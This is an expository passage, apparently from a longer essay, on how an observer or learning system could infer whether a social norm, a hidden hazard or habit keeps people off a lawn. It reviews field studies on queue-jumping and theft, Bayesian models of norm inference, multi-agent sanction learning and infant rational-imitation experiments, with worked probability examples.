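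Keuschnigg and Wolbring (2015), in *Disorder, social capital, and norm violation*, varied what people gave up by complying. They left an apparently lost letter in front of a postbox in Munich, with a banknote visible through the envelope's window. In clean surroundings, 10 per cent of passers-by stole the letter when it held €5, and the reported totals imply that about 14 per cent did when it held €100. With only 90 people at each amount, the true difference could be larger or zero.

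Compliance hardly changed when the temptation was 20 times larger, but stealing €100 is also a more serious offence than stealing €5, so the penalty may have risen too. Something similar could happen in the courtyard if the only way to save more distance was to walk through the flower beds.

### Norms that give way, and habits that don't

People may hold a norm and still break it when following it takes too much effort. If the diversion made the paved way 150 metres long, fewer than 1 per cent of walkers in the model would take it, although they would still value following the norm as much as saving 50 metres of walking. A learner that tested only this length would wrongly conclude there was no norm. It would do better to start with small increases and note the length at which people begin to leave the paved way.

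The norm may also contain an exception for the case the learner is testing. People who would rebuke a colleague for crossing the lawn to save 14 seconds might not object if she ran across it to help a child who had fallen. If everyone crosses in an emergency, they may be acting as the norm allows, so the learner has found out little about whether a norm applies on an ordinary afternoon.

The opposite mistake is to treat persistence as proof of a norm. A visitor who hasn't noticed the gap in the hedge will walk 120 metres as readily as 70. So may someone who started going that way when builders fenced off the lawn and has kept doing so out of habit. And someone who would walk up to 50 metres further to pass the roses has the same switching point as someone who would do so to respect a ban.

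The learner can look for differences in how these explanations behave over time and between people:

- A habit should weaken as people notice the longer walk, and newcomers shouldn't have it at all.
- Ignorance should end once a walker has seen the gap.
- A taste for roses should matter less in January.

None of these checks is conclusive. For example, a newcomer may copy the regular users, and a norm may weaken if enough people start to cross.

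Gächter and colleagues had one group do the traffic-light task alone three times, which gives some evidence on whether compliance persists. Among those who had answered the questions about earnings, compliance was 50 per cent in the first round, 63 in the second and 59 in the third. If people had waited only because they had overlooked the cost, we would expect compliance to fall once they had paid it. But three rounds of a short task are a weak test of habit, and the repetition may even have helped to create one.

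### Looking for cost differences in existing records

A learner often can't lengthen a path, but the inconvenience of following it varies anyway, and old recordings may contain enough of that variation to be useful. In the courtyard, the obvious source is weather. When the muddy grass dries out, the share of people on the pavement should fall steeply if there is no norm, but only slightly if there is one.

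But the weather affects more than the ground. Sunshine may bring visitors who don't know the local rules, and a caretaker may enforce a ban only when the grass is wet. The learner can partly allow for this by watching a similar lawn that people are free to cross. If pavement use drops sharply there on the first dry day but hardly changes in the courtyard, a general effect of good weather is a poor explanation for the difference.

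Carrying a load changes the effort of walking for one person at a time. Suppose a heavy box doubles the effort of every metre, so that crossing the grass saves the equivalent of 40 metres instead of 20. The share of people on the pavement should then fall from 12 to 2 per cent without a norm, and from 95 to 73 per cent with a norm still worth 50 metres. A pram or a trolley may instead raise that share, because its wheels sink into the grass. The learner also has to consider whether others make allowances for people carrying heavy boxes, because the norm would then be worth less than 50 metres to those people.

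People in a hurry are useful to watch, but those who are often late may also care less about rules in general, so it is better to compare the same person on early and late days than to compare punctual and unpunctual people. Even then, a whole crowd may be late at once, such as when a lecture overruns, and people may be influenced by what they see others do. In Munich, Keuschnigg and Wolbring watched pedestrians at red lights when there was no traffic. Of those who saw nobody else cross on red, 18 per cent crossed, compared with 45 per cent of those who saw someone cross. The second group contained only 29 people, and the researchers didn't assign anyone to it, so people who arrived with rule-breakers may have differed in other ways.

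A similar problem affects research on whether disorder causes crime. Lanfear, Matsueda and Beach review this research in *Broken Windows, Informal Social Control, and Crime*. One theory they discuss is that disorder and crime occur together only because both depend on how much neighbours keep each other in check. In the courtyard, exam week might make everyone hurry and also keep the caretaker indoors, so either could explain a rise in crossing that week.

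Pavement closures are probably the best source of variation, because their causes, such as a burst pipe, are unrelated to how people feel about the lawn. Still, people may assume that a closure suspends the ban on walking on the grass, especially if workmen are already doing so. People who arrive in the first hour of a closure haven't yet seen a trail of footprints across the lawn, but they are also the most likely to be acting from habit. By the end of the week the habit may have faded, but the footprints will be visible.

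## Reading how people respond to someone who deviates

People's routes show how strongly they avoid the grass, but not whether they avoid it because of thorns or because a norm forbids crossing it. When somebody does cross, the two explanations predict different reactions. People who know about thorns will probably tell the walker to watch her feet. People who uphold a norm may tell her that she shouldn't be there, and she may apologise or make an excuse.

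Suppose five walkers on dry days have taken the pavement, so a norm and hidden thorns are each about 50 per cent likely, and the sixth walker crosses. The crossing itself doesn't favour either explanation, because the choice model gives it a 5 per cent chance under both. Someone then calls out that walking there isn't allowed. If a crossing draws such a rebuke 30 per cent of the time when there is a norm and 2 per cent of the time when there are only thorns, the rebuke favours the norm by 15 to 1 and raises its probability to 94 per cent. These rates are invented, and a real learner would have to estimate them in places where it already knew the rules.

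### Warnings and rebukes

Someone who walks through mud when a dry path is available has chosen an inconvenient route but hasn't broken a norm. Onlookers may be surprised, or tell her about the path, but they have no complaint against her. They are more likely to criticize someone who has broken a norm, and Hart treated such criticism as a mark of a rule.

| Response | What it suggests | Why it could mislead |
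|---|---|---|
| "Why are you going all the way round?" | No norm or hazard that the speaker knows of | The speaker may be new, or exempt from the ban |
| "The path is easier" | Convenience | It may be a polite way to enforce a ban |
| "Mind the thorns" | A hidden cost | The lawn may be forbidden as well |
| "Careful, keep off" | Either a hazard or a norm | The words fit both equally well |
| "Nobody's allowed on there" | A norm | The speaker may be mistaken |
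| Someone reports the walker to the caretaker | A norm | They may be worried about the walker's safety |
| The walker apologises or gives an excuse | A norm that the walker knows of | She may be sorry about her muddy shoes |
| The walker checks that nobody is looking | A norm that the walker knows of | She may just feel foolish |
| Nobody says anything | Weak evidence against a norm | Perhaps nobody saw |

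A gardener worried about thorns and a caretaker worried about the turf might both shout "Careful, keep off". The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, but the person's other reactions may help distinguish the two motives. A warning is no longer useful once the walker has crossed unhurt, so someone who keeps complaining probably objects to the crossing itself. Someone who stops people in sandals but ignores people in thick boots is probably thinking of thorns.

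The walker's own behaviour is informative too. If she glances at the caretaker's window before stepping onto the grass, she is probably worried about what people will think, since thorns would hurt just as much with nobody watching. If she flinches halfway across, the learner has evidence that the ground is painful to walk on.

An excuse suggests that the walker thinks she needs one, but it can also prevent a rebuke. *If others jump to the queue front, how long I will wait?* (Krawczyk, Gronek and colleagues, 2014) summarises a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues on requests to use a photocopier. Requests succeeded 60 per cent of the time without a reason, 94 per cent when the person claimed to be in a rush, and 93 per cent when the only reason was that the person had to make copies, which is hardly a reason. People in the courtyard might accept a walker's excuse just as easily, so the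 learner shouldn't conclude from their tolerance that there is no norm.

### The tray and the crumpled paper

People seem to use others' responses in much this way. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, showed two illustrated stories to 200 Americans online. In the first, which involves a possible obligation, Bailey finishes a meal in a restaurant with a tray-return station and leaves the tray behind. Casey, unnoticed by Bailey, sees this and can either ask Bailey to return the tray or say nothing. In the second, which involves a possible prohibition, Avery drops a crumpled piece of paper in the street and Darcy, also unnoticed, can ask Avery to pick it up.

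Participants read both stories and answered one of five randomly chosen sets of questions about each. Four of the sets asked how likely the norm was to begin with, what the characters probably wanted, and how they would probably act given a norm, a desire or both. The fifth asked what participants would conclude about the norm and the characters' desires after seeing what the characters did. Tan and Ong used the answers to the first four sets to calibrate Bayesian models, then compared the models' inferences with the answers to the fifth.

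They considered three causal models of how a norm affects action:

- In the fully connected model, a norm changes what people want and also affects their actions directly.
- In the joint-effect model, norms and desires both affect actions, but a norm doesn't change what people want.
- In the desire-mediation model, a norm affects actions only by changing what people want.

They also tested two cut-down models, one without norms and one without desires. The table shows how strongly each model's conclusions correlated with people's judgements.

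| Model | Returning the tray | Littering |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint effect | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire mediation | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

The three main models ranked in opposite orders in the two stories. In the tray story, the model without norms did as well as the fully connected one. Each correlation is based on only a few average judgements, so a high value is weak evidence that people reason as the model does.

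Tan and Ong had more direct evidence for the fully connected model. Participants thought the characters would be more likely to want the tray returned if a norm required it, which counts against the joint-effect model. They also thought a norm would make compliance and enforcement more likely even when the characters' desires stayed the same, which counts against desire mediation. Tan and Ong suggest that littering distinguished the models better because prohibitions tend to conflict with what people want. In the desire-mediation model, Avery's wish to drop the paper explained most of the littering, so the predicted belief in the norm stayed too high.

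In both stories, participants thought a norm less likely after seeing a violation, but their belief in it rose again if the onlooker then enforced it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a diner is 80 per cent sure that people are supposed to return their trays. She thinks 20 per cent of people would leave their trays if there were a norm, and 60 per cent if there weren't. She also thinks an onlooker would object 40 per cent of the time if there were a norm, and 10 per cent if there weren't. When Bailey leaves the tray, her belief in the norm falls to 57 per cent. It then rises to 84 per cent if Casey objects, or falls to 47 per cent if Casey says nothing.

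Some limits of the experiment matter for the courtyard. Many participants were almost certain of the norms before anything happened, so the study was better at detecting falls in belief than rises. The stories also made clear that Casey and Darcy had seen everything, and neither story included a hidden hazard. The results therefore show that people can separate a norm from a personal desire, but not that they can separate it from a physical drawback they don't know about.

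### Pushing into a queue

Casey may want the tray returned for personal reasons, such as needing the table. Queues pose the same problem, because someone who pushes in both breaks a norm and makes everyone behind wait longer. The psychologist Stanley Milgram and colleagues published a field experiment on queue-jumping in 1986. According to PsyBlog's *Do You Challenge Queue-Jumpers and Line-Cutters?*, the researchers' assistants went to 129 queues at betting shops, railway stations and other places in New York. An assistant stepped in between the third and fourth person, said "Excuse me, I'd like to get in here", and faced forward. The assistant left after a minute, or sooner if someone objected.

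In some queues, two assistants pushed in together. In others, one or two other assistants were already queuing just behind the spot where the intruder entered. These "buffers" did nothing about the intrusion, but their presence put the first real customer further from the intruder.

Somebody reacted to the intruder in only about half of the queues. Krawczyk and colleagues report that people took physical action, from a tap on the shoulder to pushing the intruder out, in 10 per cent of queues. They objected aloud in 21 per cent, and gave dirty looks or gestured in 15 per cent. The next table, also from their summary, shows the percentage of people at each position who objected.

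| Intruders | Buffers | Just ahead of the intruder | First behind | Second behind | Third behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 22.7% | 36.4% | 14.3% | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 12.5% | Buffer | 16.7% | 0% |
| 1 | 2 | 5% | Buffer | Buffer | 0% |
| 2 | 0 | 21.7% | 86.9% | 43.5% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 1 | 10% | Buffer | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 10% | Buffer | Buffer | 15% |

People behind the intruder objected more than people in front, which Psychology in Action's *Milgram's Other Work* interprets as a sign of self-interest. Self-interest is probably part of the explanation, but people just ahead of the intruder lose nothing, and more than a fifth of them still objected when there was one intruder and no buffers. Even more may have been willing to object, since people facing forward may not have noticed the intrusion.

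Self-interest also doesn't explain why some people behind an intruder objected more often than others. Each of them loses one place, yet the second person behind the intruder objected less than half as often as the first. France Leclerc, whose team also studied queues, told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that others expect the person right behind an intruder to speak up. If so, people share expectations about who should enforce the norm as well as about the norm itself.

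The comparison between one and two intruders is harder to interpret because a second intruder both doubles the wait and makes the offence worse. *Neural architecture of social punishment* has a similar problem. In its supplementary study, 247 people considered queue-jumping most serious near the front, where it also delays the most people.

Psychology in Action suggests that silent bystanders may discourage others from objecting, but the evidence in the table is mixed. With one intruder, the second person behind objected about equally often whether the person in front was a customer or a silent buffer. With two intruders, the rate was 43.5 per cent behind a customer and 20 per cent behind a buffer. Each figure covers at most two dozen people, so the difference between these results could easily be due to chance.

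A better way to tell whether people object to the broken norm or to losing their place is to ask how they feel when someone pushes in behind them. Helweg-Larsen and LoMonaco (2008), in *Queuing Among U2 Fans*, asked this of fans queuing overnight for good places at a concert. Fans found it upsetting even though they lost no place. In a second survey, of 206 fans, respondents said they would be equally upset by an intruder in front of or behind them, according to the British Psychological Society. The researchers noted that fans might still be protecting themselves, since any threat to the order of the queue could end in chaos. Fans were also describing how they would feel, which may differ from what they would do.

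The objections in New York therefore probably reflect both the norm and the lost place, but the experiment can't show how much each contributed. In the courtyard, one person crossing the lawn delays nobody else, so most objectors have less to gain, except for the gardener who has to reseed it.

### A learner trained on sanctions

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built simulated agents that learn what their group disapproves of. The agents can punish one another by zapping them with a beam. Whenever one agent has the chance to zap another, the system records what the first agent saw and whether it fired, counting a zap as disapproval and its absence as approval. Every agent receives all these records.

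Each agent uses the records to train a classifier, a network that looks at a scene and gives the probability, *Ψ*, that the group would punish the agent in it. Training reduces a penalty, which for each event is

−log *Ψ* if a punishment followed, and −log(1 − *Ψ*) if none did

A classifier that gives punishment a probability of 0.9 has a penalty of about 0.1 if the punishment happens and 2.3 if it doesn't. The agent then earns a bonus for zapping when *Ψ* is at least 0.5 and loses points for zapping when *Ψ* is lower. Otherwise, it learns by trial and error to collect rewards, and it can lose some when it is zapped. Agents therefore learn both to punish what the group punishes and to avoid doing it themselves.

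Vinitsky and colleagues tested this in two games. In the first, 16 agents could replant a field with red, green or blue berries. Each colour grew faster the more of the field it covered, so the group did best by agreeing on one, but half the agents preferred red and half green. Replanting also took time that an agent could have spent eating. In the second, apples grew only if the agents concentrated on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution, and each agent would rather eat apples than clean.

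In both games, groups with the classifier earned more on average than groups without it. In the berry game, the most common colour came to cover more than half the field. The number of zaps stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the cleaning game, so the improvement must have come from a change in how the agents used them. Some groups settled on blue berries, which none of the agents preferred, because chance patterns in early planting and punishment had reinforced themselves. Agents that learned only from the sanctions they witnessed did better than agents without a classifier, but not as well as agents with the public records.

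These simulations don't test whether an outsider could discover an existing norm, since the agents created the norms as they learned them. They also avoid the ambiguity of "Careful, keep off", because the designers specified which events were sanctions and gave every agent that information. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that drivers honk both to admonish each other and to warn of danger. A learner in the courtyard would have to separate rebukes from warnings before it trained the classifier, or it might mistake warnings about thorns for disapproval of people who step on them.

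The agents could also recognise offenders unusually easily, because each agent's colour showed what work it had last done. The classifier could identify an idle agent from a single image. A person who has crossed a lawn rarely shows it so clearly.

### When nobody objects

When people mostly follow a norm, a learner sees few violations. If 5 per cent of dry-day walkers cross the lawn and one crossing in ten draws a rebuke, the learner will see one rebuke for every 200 walkers. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents had a related problem, because once punishment had eliminated a behaviour, the records contained no new examples of it. When the classifier kept learning, the group's earnings rose sharply and then fell, possibly because it forgot what the group used to punish. The researchers therefore stopped training it after a set time. A learner in the courtyard could similarly give weight to old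 rebukes, but it would then be slow to notice if the college opened the lawn.

The learner can also look for people enforcing a norm before anyone breaks it, such as a parent calling a child back from the edge of the grass or a colleague telling a newcomer about the rule. Milgram and colleagues had their assistants break the norm, which produces data quickly but imposes on people who never agreed to take part.

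Many violations go unpunished even when people see them. PsyBlog lists some of Milgram's explanations for why people in queues stay silent about violations. People who all face the same way find it hard to act as a group, a person who steps out to object may lose their own place, and a fight would delay everybody. Research on informal norms usually relies on close-knit groups that can punish offenders, so *The Social Norms of Waiting in Line* (2018) describes it as a puzzle that queues of strangers work at all.

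Silence after a violation is stronger evidence against a norm the more often people would object if the norm existed. Suppose they never object when there is no norm. If they object to half of all violations when there is one, each violation that passes in silence halves the odds of a norm. If they object to only 5 per cent, as in the queues with one intruder and two buffers, each silence lowers the odds by only a twentieth.

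A classifier can allow for this if it compares how often different behaviours are punished, rather than checking whether a single behaviour is usually punished. Suppose 1,000 people walk through the courtyard in view of others. Fifty cross the grass, and 5 of them are rebuked. The other 950 take the pavement, and 1 of them is rebuked, perhaps for dropping litter. Only 10 per cent of crossings drew a rebuke, so a classifier trained on the raw records would score crossing below the 0.5 threshold and treat it as approved. Vinitsky and colleagues instead average the training loss separately over punished and unpunished events, which gives the two groups equal weight. Crossings make up 83 per cent of the rebuked walks and 4.5 per cent of the others, so the ideal output for crossing is 0.83/(0.83 + 0.045), or about 0.95, and the classifier would treat crossing as disapproved.

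Silence is also uninformative if nobody was watching. The simulation counts it as approval only when another agent was in range and able to fire. A learner could apply the same test to people, but it would also need to judge whether they noticed the deviation, since the silence of someone reading a book on a bench by the lawn is little evidence of approval.

Even an attentive onlooker may stay silent because the norm has an exception. Allon (2016), in *Cutting in Lines*, describes airport queues where people let through anyone about to miss a flight, and a paediatrician in Haifa who used a sign to ask patients to let urgent cases go first. In queues for scarce goods, people respond aggressively to the same behaviour. People may also disagree about the exceptions. Krawczyk and colleagues cite interviews from a 1967 overnight queue for tickets at a Melbourne stadium, where people took turns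 holding places for each other. Of 95 people near the front, 39 per cent belonged to a shift system, but only 25 per cent considered place-keeping permissible. A learner that saw someone return to a held place without protest could easily misread the rule about pushing in.

### Objections without a norm

The simulated agents sometimes zapped rivals just to get at the berries, and people punish for private reasons too. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2017) studied a game in which four players could pay money into a common pot. In one version, every unit paid in returned only 0.8 units to the group, so contributions made the group poorer. Players contributed an average of 0.7 units a round when they couldn't punish each other, and 3.4 when they could. Those who contributed less than their co-players received an average of 1.20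 units of punishment a round, but those who contributed more still received 0.35. A learner that treated every punishment as a response to a violation would therefore have made some mistakes.

The punishers mostly said they wanted fairness or higher contributions. Abbink and colleagues recognised that this could also describe players using threats to extort money, so they showed the game to other people and asked how appropriate each contribution was, rewarding them for matching the most common answer. More than half rated contributing nothing as very inappropriate, which suggests that the punishment reflected a shared expectation. The ratings couldn't show whether people held this view only because others did, as with a social norm, or would have held it regardless. Still, a learner in the courtyard could ask a similar question to check whether anyone else shares an angry bystander's view.

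Sincere enforcers can also be wrong about the norm. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016) tested 96 three-year-olds in two experiments. An adult took some objects out of a bag and did something arbitrary with them, such as pushing one along with a piece of wood. A puppet that had been "asleep" then got much the same result in a different way, so the children had no practical reason to correct it.

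The adult made eye contact with some children and showed them the action. Others only saw a stranger do it, on purpose or by accident. In the second experiment the objects were junk from a rubbish bag, to make it even less likely that there was a proper way to use them. Each child saw four such scenes, and the researchers counted how many led to a protest.

| Adult's action | Average protests out of 4, first experiment | Average protests out of 4, with junk |
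|---|---|---|
| Shown to the child | 1.56 | 0.94 |
| Done on purpose by a stranger | 1.13 | 0.81 |
| Done by accident | 0.38 | 0.19 |

The children protested more when the adult had acted on purpose than by accident, although no rule existed and nobody had told them of one. If they had only been correcting a clumsy puppet, the adult's intention shouldn't have mattered. Protest was fairly rare overall, perhaps because some children were shy. Schmidt and colleagues don't think children treat every deliberate action as a norm. They expect children to infer a norm where none exists mainly when an action has no obvious purpose beyond itself.

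The count included remarks such as "You should not do it this way!", instructions such as "Not like this!", demonstrations of the adult's method, and telling on the puppet. A bare "No!" was too vague to count. Two coders agreed well when applying these categories, so observers with a detailed scheme can classify responses fairly reliably. But an instruction or a demonstration could be friendly advice, and the totals don't show how many children used words like "should" or "wrong".

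When a stranger acted on purpose with junk objects, the children protested in about 20 per cent of scenes. If they would protest in 40 per cent when a norm existed, one protest would favour a norm by only 2 to 1. Adults may be more careful, but a newcomer who has seen everyone walk round the lawn could also wrongly infer a norm and scold the first person to cross. The learner should therefore give more weight to how many different people object than to how often one person does, and should also consider whether the walker and the bystanders accept the criticism.

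Such a mistake may create a real norm. When Abbink and colleagues showed 30 people records of earlier games with punishment, those who saw more punishment judged it worse to contribute nothing. The records came from different groups, so other differences between the games may also have affected their judgments. But if people do learn what is wrong by watching what others punish, a few confident newcomers could start a norm against crossing a lawn that nobody had meant to protect, by punishing those who cross it.

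## Changing the rule and the surroundings separately

Rebukes are rare and sometimes mistaken, and lengthening the detour leaves both the ban and the thorns in place. A learner can test the explanations more directly by watching what people do when only the rule or only the ground changes.

In the courtyard, the college can keep or lift a ban on crossing the grass, and the gardener can leave or clear the thorns. Clearing the thorns removes the pavement's physical advantage. These choices give four situations, called a two-by-two design. The table shows the share of walkers that the courtyard choice model predicts will take the pavement on a dry day, depending on what keeps them off the grass. Neither change affects this share if the thorns or ban it would remove were never there.

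| What keeps people off the grass | Ban kept, ground unchanged | Ban kept, thorns cleared | Ban lifted, ground unchanged | Ban lifted, thorns cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A norm worth 50 metres | 95% | 95% | 12% | 12% |
| Thorns worth 50 metres | 95% | 12% | 95% | 12% |
| A norm and thorns worth 25 metres each | 95% | 62% | 62% | 12% |
| A norm and thorns worth 50 metres each | Over 99% | 95% | 95% | 12% |
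| Habit, in nearly everyone | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

If only a norm or only thorns keep people on the pavement, changing either one shows which. But if both are present and either would be enough by itself, removing one makes little difference. A learner that saw only the ban lifted one week and only the thorns cleared another would find 95 per cent of people on the pavement both times, and might conclude that they walked there out of habit. It would have to see both removed together to discover that the ban and the thorns had kept people there.

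The two factors may also be connected. Suppose the college banned walking on the grass only because of the thorns. Once the gardener clears them, people may stop caring about the ban even though nobody has lifted it. The share on the pavement would then fall to 12 per cent, as if there had never been a norm. The learner could recognise the old norm only from earlier evidence, such as a rebuke to someone whose thick boots made the thorns harmless.

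### Opening the lawn for a day

Suppose the learner thinks a norm and hidden thorns are equally likely explanations for why people avoid the lawn. On a dry morning the college announces that anyone may cross it that day, and somebody does. The probability of crossing is 0.88 if only a norm had kept people off, and 0.047 if only thorns had. The crossing therefore favours the norm by about 19 to 1, which raises its probability from 50 to 95 per cent. If the person takes the pavement instead, the evidence favours thorns by about 8 to 1.

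When the lawn was closed and plain convenience was the only rival explanation, a crossing favored convenience over a norm by the same 19 to 1. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the walker thinks the rule applies at that moment.

The calculation assumes that every walker has heard the announcement. If only half have, seeing someone cross still favours the norm by about 10 to 1, but seeing someone stay on the pavement now favours thorns by less than 2 to 1, because she may not know that the lawn is open. The college should therefore put a notice at both doors.

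People may also infer from the announcement that the thorns are gone, since a college is unlikely to invite them to walk on thorns. If three in ten of those who know about the thorns assume that the gardener has cleared them, the probability of a crossing with thorns alone rises from 5 to 30 per cent, and the ratio falls from 19 to about 3. A notice could prevent some people from assuming this by adding that nobody has worked on the lawn. The first few walkers of the day are the most informative, because later ones may have seen somebody cross unharmed.

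One crossing can't rule out thorns. If a norm and thorns were each worth 25 metres, 38 per cent of people would cross the open lawn, compared with 88 per cent if the norm had been the only obstacle. Watching about ten people who choose independently would usually be enough to distinguish the two cases.

### Mats that look like an invitation

Suppose the college keeps its ban and the gardener lays firm mats across the grass from door to door. If the mats changed only the ground, a crossing would favour thorns over a norm as the explanation by 19 to 1. But a line of mats between two doors looks like a path, and people may reasonably assume somebody wants them to use it. If everyone takes the mats as permission, a crossing is equally probable under both explanations, so the ratio is 1 to 1. If half do, it is about 1.9 to 1. A learner that overlooked this would treat very weak evidence as strong,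 and might decide there had never been a norm.

It is hard to remove the permission without causing another problem. A sign saying that the ban still applies would work only if there was already a ban. Otherwise, it would create one. If the gardener cleared the thorns at night and left the lawn looking the same, people would keep avoiding thorns they believed were still there. The learner needs walkers' beliefs about the ground to change while their beliefs about the rule stay the same.

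Lending thick boots to half the walkers, chosen at random, might come closer. The boots protect against thorns without changing the lawn. If the walkers in boots cross it and the others go around, the others are probably avoiding the thorns. But someone lent boots may suspect she is supposed to walk somewhere rough.

### From a group to one person

Opening the lawn on some days and not on others shows how many people cross in each case, but it doesn't directly show what any one person would have done. A counterfactual is a question about a particular case, such as whether the woman who took the pavement on Tuesday would have crossed if the lawn had been open that day. Nobody can observe her choice under both conditions on the same day.

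Suppose 95 of 100 walkers take the pavement when the lawn is closed, and 12 of 100 similar walkers do when it is open. If opening the lawn never makes anyone avoid it, those 12 would also take the pavement when it is closed, so the ban accounts for the other 83 of the 95. The probability that the woman was on the pavement because of the ban is then 83/95, or 87 per cent. But the 5 people who cross the closed lawn may do so because they enjoy breaking the rule, and would take the pavement if the lawn were open. In that case only 7 people would take the pavement either way, the ban accounts for 88 of the 95, and the probability is 93 per cent.

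The range is narrow because nearly everyone changed route. If instead 60 of 100 people took the pavement when the lawn was closed and 40 when it was open, the ban could be the reason for anywhere from 20 to all 60 of them taking the pavement.

Several assumptions carry the result from the group to the woman:

- The people who walk through on open days are like those who walk through on closed days. Choosing the open days at random from among the dry ones makes this more likely.
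- The announcement changed the norm and nothing else that matters to walkers.
- People choose their routes independently. Otherwise, opening the lawn to everyone could affect her differently from opening it to her alone.
- She is typical of the people on the pavement. If she was wearing sandals, the learner needs the figures for people in sandals.

Watching the same woman on an open day and a closed day would help with the last of these, although she might be in more of a hurry on one day than the other.

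### An adult with her hands full

Developmental psychologists have used a similar comparison to study how infants interpret an odd action. In 1988 Meltzoff showed 14-month-olds an adult who lit up a box by touching it with her forehead. A week later two-thirds of them did the same, although pressing it by hand would have been easier. *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds* (Gergely, Bekkering and Király, 2001) suggested that the infants noticed that the adult's hands were free and inferred that she must have a good reason for using her head.

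To test this, they showed some infants an obvious physical reason for the action. The adult said she was cold and asked for a blanket. For 14 infants she held it tightly round herself with both hands, and for 13 she draped it over her shoulders and left her hands free. She then lit a lamp with her forehead three times for both groups. A week later, 69 per cent of the infants who had seen her with her hands free copied the head touch, compared with 21 per cent of those who had seen her with her hands occupied, according to figures published in 2002. All the infants also pressed the lamp by hand. In the hands-occupied group, over half of the infants who didn't copy the adult pointed at her, often smiling or giggling, so forgetting doesn't seem to explain the lower figure.

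The experiment is about the reasons for an action, and doesn't itself show that infants infer norms. Nobody stated a rule or criticised anyone, and the researchers didn't test whether infants thought other people ought to use their heads. Gergely and colleagues thought infants might be looking for an advantage in using the head, which is closer to the hidden thorns than to a ban on crossing the lawn. Of the two factors in the two-by-two design, the experiment varied only the physical one.

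### What else the blanket changed

A blanket wrapped round an adult's whole upper body also looks strange. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, suspected that it distracted infants from the head touch, so that fewer noticed and copied it. An unnoticed difference like this can produce the expected effect for a different reason. Infants would copy the wrapped-up adult less whether they were reasoning about her hands or distracted by her blanket. The original comparison can't show which explanation is right, just as watching someone cross on mats can't show whether the reason is thorns or a ban.

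Beisert and colleagues therefore added a condition in which the two explanations predict different results. The adult wrapped herself in the blanket at the start of a five-minute warm-up and played with the infant without using her hands, for instance by kicking a ball. By the time she touched the lamp, the blanket was familiar but her hands were still occupied. If infants were reasoning about her hands, few should have copied her. But 11 of 15 did, compared with 4 of 14 in the original version.

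They also tried adding a distraction, two red smiley faces on the table, while the adult's hands were free. Eight of 15 infants copied her, which was not reliably different from either of the original conditions. The Max Planck Society's *Young infant imitation not guided by rational thinking* (2012) nevertheless described this as a considerable drop and said the results ruled out rational thinking as the reason for infants' selective copying, which is a lot to conclude from two groups of 15. The warm-up may also have changed more than the blanket's novelty, since an infant who has watched an adult play without her hands for five minutes might take the head touch as part of the game.

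The distraction explanation has since lost some support. Buttelmann, Schieler and colleagues (2017), in *Infants' and adults' looking behavior does not indicate perceptual distraction*, tracked the eyes of 34 infants and found that they looked at the action about equally in both conditions. But these infants didn't copy selectively, so the experiment can't show why infants in other studies did.

Posture is another possible explanation. An infant who leans forward to touch a lamp with her head usually puts her hands on the table for support, as the adult did when her hands were free. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017) describes experiments by Paulus and colleagues in which infants often copied an adult whose hands were occupied holding two balls on the table, but whose posture still matched theirs.

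### Whether the effect holds up

In *Beyond rational imitation*, Király, Csibra and Gergely themselves revised the original explanation, acknowledging that it was unfalsifiable as it stood because it counted both copying and not copying as signs of rationality. They then tested 69 infants in a two-by-two experiment that varied whether the adult's hands were free and whether she engaged with the infant. When she made eye contact and called the infant by name, infants copied her more if her hands were free. When she did the same thing without looking at or speaking to the infant, whether her hands were free made no reliable difference. In their analysis, neither factor had a reliable effect by itself.

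This design also changed two things at once, because the adult who engaged with the infants stayed in the room when they tried the lamp, while the adult who didn't engage with them did not stay. A further experiment separated the two factors and found that infants whom the adult had engaged with copied the head touch about as often whether or not she was there a week later.

Király and colleagues propose that an adult's eye contact and speech lead infants to expect something worth learning, and that if the adult's hands are free, infants learn that people ought to light this lamp with their heads. This is closer to a norm, but the experiments measured only whether infants copied the action. An infant who used her head because she thought it worked better would have scored the same.

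Heimann and colleagues found no effect of whether the adult's hands were free in two experiments with 63 children, one in a laboratory and one at home or in day care. The adult didn't shiver or say she was cold, so some children may not have understood why she was holding the blanket.

| Study | Copied when hands were free | Copied when hands were occupied |
|---|---|---|
| Gergely and colleagues | 69% of 13 | 21% of 14 |
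| Beisert and colleagues, original version | 71% of 14 | 29% of 14 |
| Beisert and colleagues, familiar blanket | Not tested | 73% of 15 |
| Király and colleagues, adult engaging with the infant | 65% | 24% |
| Heimann and colleagues | 46% of 26 | 46% of 37 |

Two other studies tested the same children in both conditions, which comes closer to showing what one child would have done in each. In Gellén and Buttelmann (2017), *Fourteen-month-olds adapt their imitative behavior in light of a model’s constraints*, an adult turned on a lamp with her head and a sound-box by sitting on it. Infants copied these actions more often when her hands had been free. But in Gellén and Buttelmann (2019), *Rational imitation declines within the second year of life*, 293 children aged 18, 24 and 36 months showed no reliable difference between the conditions. Older children copied more overall. After copying,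 children aged two and over also looked at the adult more than 14-month-olds had, which may mean they were copying partly for social reasons.

*Rational imitation in 12-month-old infants*, by Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues, is the closest match to the courtyard. An adult made a toy animal reach its destination in an unusual way, either because a barrier blocked the more direct way or for no visible reason. Király and colleagues count this study among the successful replications. It has no blanket to draw an infant's attention, although a barrier can do that too.

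Selective copying at around 14 months therefore seems to be real under some conditions, but it is fragile, and researchers still disagree about its cause. The experiment's history is more useful for the courtyard than its result, because ten years passed before anyone published a test of what else the blanket might have changed. A learner that alters a courtyard should likewise expect to overlook other things its alteration changed.

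### When others share a detour

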